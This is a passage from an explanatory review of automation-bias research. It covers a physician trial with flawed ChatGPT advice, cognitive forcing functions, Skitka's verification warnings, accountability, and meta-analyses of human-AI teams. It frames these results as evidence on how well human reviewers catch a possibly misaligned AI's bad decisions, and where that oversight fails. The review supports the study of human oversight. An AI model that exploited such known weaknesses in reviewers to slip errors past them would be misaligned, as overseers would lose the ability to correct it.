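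Training in how to use AI does not remove the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course that covered the critical evaluation of AI output. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six invented cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half of the physicians, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors.

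Physicians given error-free recommendations averaged 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed ones averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The physicians' first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with error-free recommendations and 76.1% of cases with flawed ones.

These averages understate the harm from each error, because only half of the recommendations in the second group were wrong. If the errors did not affect the other three cases, the 14-point gap in first-choice diagnoses implies a gap of about 29 points on the three cases with wrong recommendations. Physicians would then have diagnosed about 62% of those cases correctly, or about 54% using the adjusted difference.

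That is better than even the very experienced radiologists did, but the tasks were different. The physicians also had other diagnostic resources, and using the chatbot was optional. About 70% consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician.

The trial shows that physicians are still vulnerable to bad advice after taking the course. It had no untrained group for comparison, so we can't tell whether the course helped.

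Other evidence protects people from bad advice only if they can use it to check the advice without too much work. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer more to an AI when its output is harder to verify. It also describes a simulated diagnostic study in which 223 health professionals did worse with wrong AI advice than with none.

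### Making people think before they accept

Some designs try to make people consider a case themselves before they accept the machine's answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three such designs, which they call cognitive forcing functions, in *To Trust or to Think*. In the first, people decided alone and could then revise their answer after seeing the AI's suggestion. In the second, they waited 30 seconds for the suggestion. In the third, they saw it only if they clicked a button.

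The 199 participants looked at pictures of meals and had to pick out the ingredient with the most carbohydrates, then replace it with a lower-carbohydrate one of similar flavour. A simulated AI suggested replacements and explained them, but picked out the wrong ingredient in a quarter of the meals. For comparison, some people saw the suggestion and explanation immediately, and others worked without AI.

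| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Forced deliberation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Chose the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Chose the AI's ingredient when the AI was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forced deliberation more than tripled the share of wrong suggestions that people replaced with the right answer. People still did much worse on meals where the AI was wrong than they would have without the AI. They also replaced many wrong suggestions with other wrong ingredients, which is why 52% avoided the AI's mistake but only 27% got the answer right.

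Overall accuracy barely changed, from 56% to 57%. Since the AI was wrong on only a quarter of the meals, these averages imply that forced deliberation lowered accuracy on the meals the AI got right, from about 72% to 67%. People seem to have rejected more good advice as well as more bad advice. An organisation that measured only average accuracy would see almost no benefit, even though forced deliberation made people much better at catching the AI's errors.

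The AI's errors in this experiment were also relatively easy to catch. People working without AI did at least as well on the meals the AI got wrong as on all the meals, so they didn't tend to make the same mistakes as the AI. Forcing reviewers to deliberate would probably help less when they do.

Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences between the three designs, so the experiment doesn't show that judging first works better than waiting. They cite earlier research in which people made better decisions when they saw the AI's recommendation only after deciding alone. Judging first at least gives the reviewer an opinion of their own to defend, but that isn't enough, since the drone operators also judged first.

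People who trusted the AI more, or liked their version of it more, did worse when it was wrong. Reviewers may therefore resist the designs that help them most. The researchers also report that forced deliberation mainly helped people who enjoy effortful thinking, but this was true only for the complete answer, which required both the right ingredient and the best replacement. On the ingredient alone, both groups improved by a similar amount (from 8% to 29% among people who enjoy effortful thinking, and from 9% to 26% among the others).

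### Warnings, second reviewers and accountability

A specific warning seems to work better than a general instruction to check. In a second experiment described in her NASA report, Skitka had 144 students do the flight task, either alone or in pairs. She told some that they could verify the aid's directives and others that they must. She taught a third group how to avoid the two typical errors, which are following a wrong directive and missing a problem the aid doesn't flag.

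| Instructions | Wrong directives followed, out of six | Share stopped |
|---|---|---|
| You can verify directives | 3.84 | 36% |
| You must verify directives | 3.31 | 45% |
| Explanation of typical errors, plus "must verify" | 2.59 | 57% |

Only the explanation made a statistically significant difference. Displaying the word "Verify" beside every directive had no effect. None of the measures reduced the number of unflagged events that students missed.

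Adding a second student didn't help either, which is discouraging for organisations that require two signatures. But the second student also had to do arithmetic problems during the flight, so someone whose only job was to check the aid might have caught more of its errors.

The explanation came just before the task, so the experiment can't show whether the benefit lasts. It does suggest that telling overseers about automation bias, as the EU's AI Act requires to some extent, can help them reject wrong advice. Knowing about the bias would not help them notice what the system fails to report.

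The evidence on accountability is mixed. In *Accountability and automation bias*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) found that students held accountable for their overall performance or decision accuracy showed less automation bias. In the simulated combat task, accountability eliminated the extra errors that students made with the less reliable aid.

In *Automation Bias*, however, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that imposing accountability on professional pilots in a flight simulator made no significant difference. Pilots who said they felt accountable made fewer errors, but careful pilots may be more likely to feel that way. Perhaps imposing accountability added little because professionals already expect to answer for their decisions.

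In a hiring experiment described in BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work*, reminding participants that the final decision was theirs also failed to improve their choices. They chose suitable candidates more often when they learned about the AI's error rates and biases, or saw ratings on several factors instead of a single score. Unlike a reminder of responsibility, knowing what kind of mistake to look for gives reviewers something new to check.

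### People and AI combined

Reviewers usually do better with an AI than without one, but often worse than the AI alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled more than 300 results from over 100 experimental studies. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). Combining them improved results when people were better than the AI and worsened them when the AI was better.

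Most of those studies used older AI systems. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, updated the research with 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of people alone and AI alone.

AI agents found the papers and extracted the results, and the researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage. The checks could have missed errors, but the finding closely matches the earlier one, which drew on an almost entirely different set of studies. The results varied widely between experiments, so the averages are a poor guide to any particular workplace.

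Meta-analyses of overall performance are a poor guide to how much bad advice people stop. In the meal experiment, people given immediate AI suggestions did better overall than people without AI (56% against 42%), but far worse on the meals that the AI got wrong (8% against 49%). A meta-analysis would count this result as a success for human-AI collaboration. If a system might be misaligned, how people perform when it is wrong matters more than how they perform overall.

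In the 2026 analysis, combinations of people and AI did better when they divided the work than when they did the same task together. This comparison is exploratory, and tasks that are easy to divide may also differ in other ways. Dividing the work also leaves the AI's share unreviewed unless someone else checks it, so it could improve average performance while letting more of the AI's bad decisions through.
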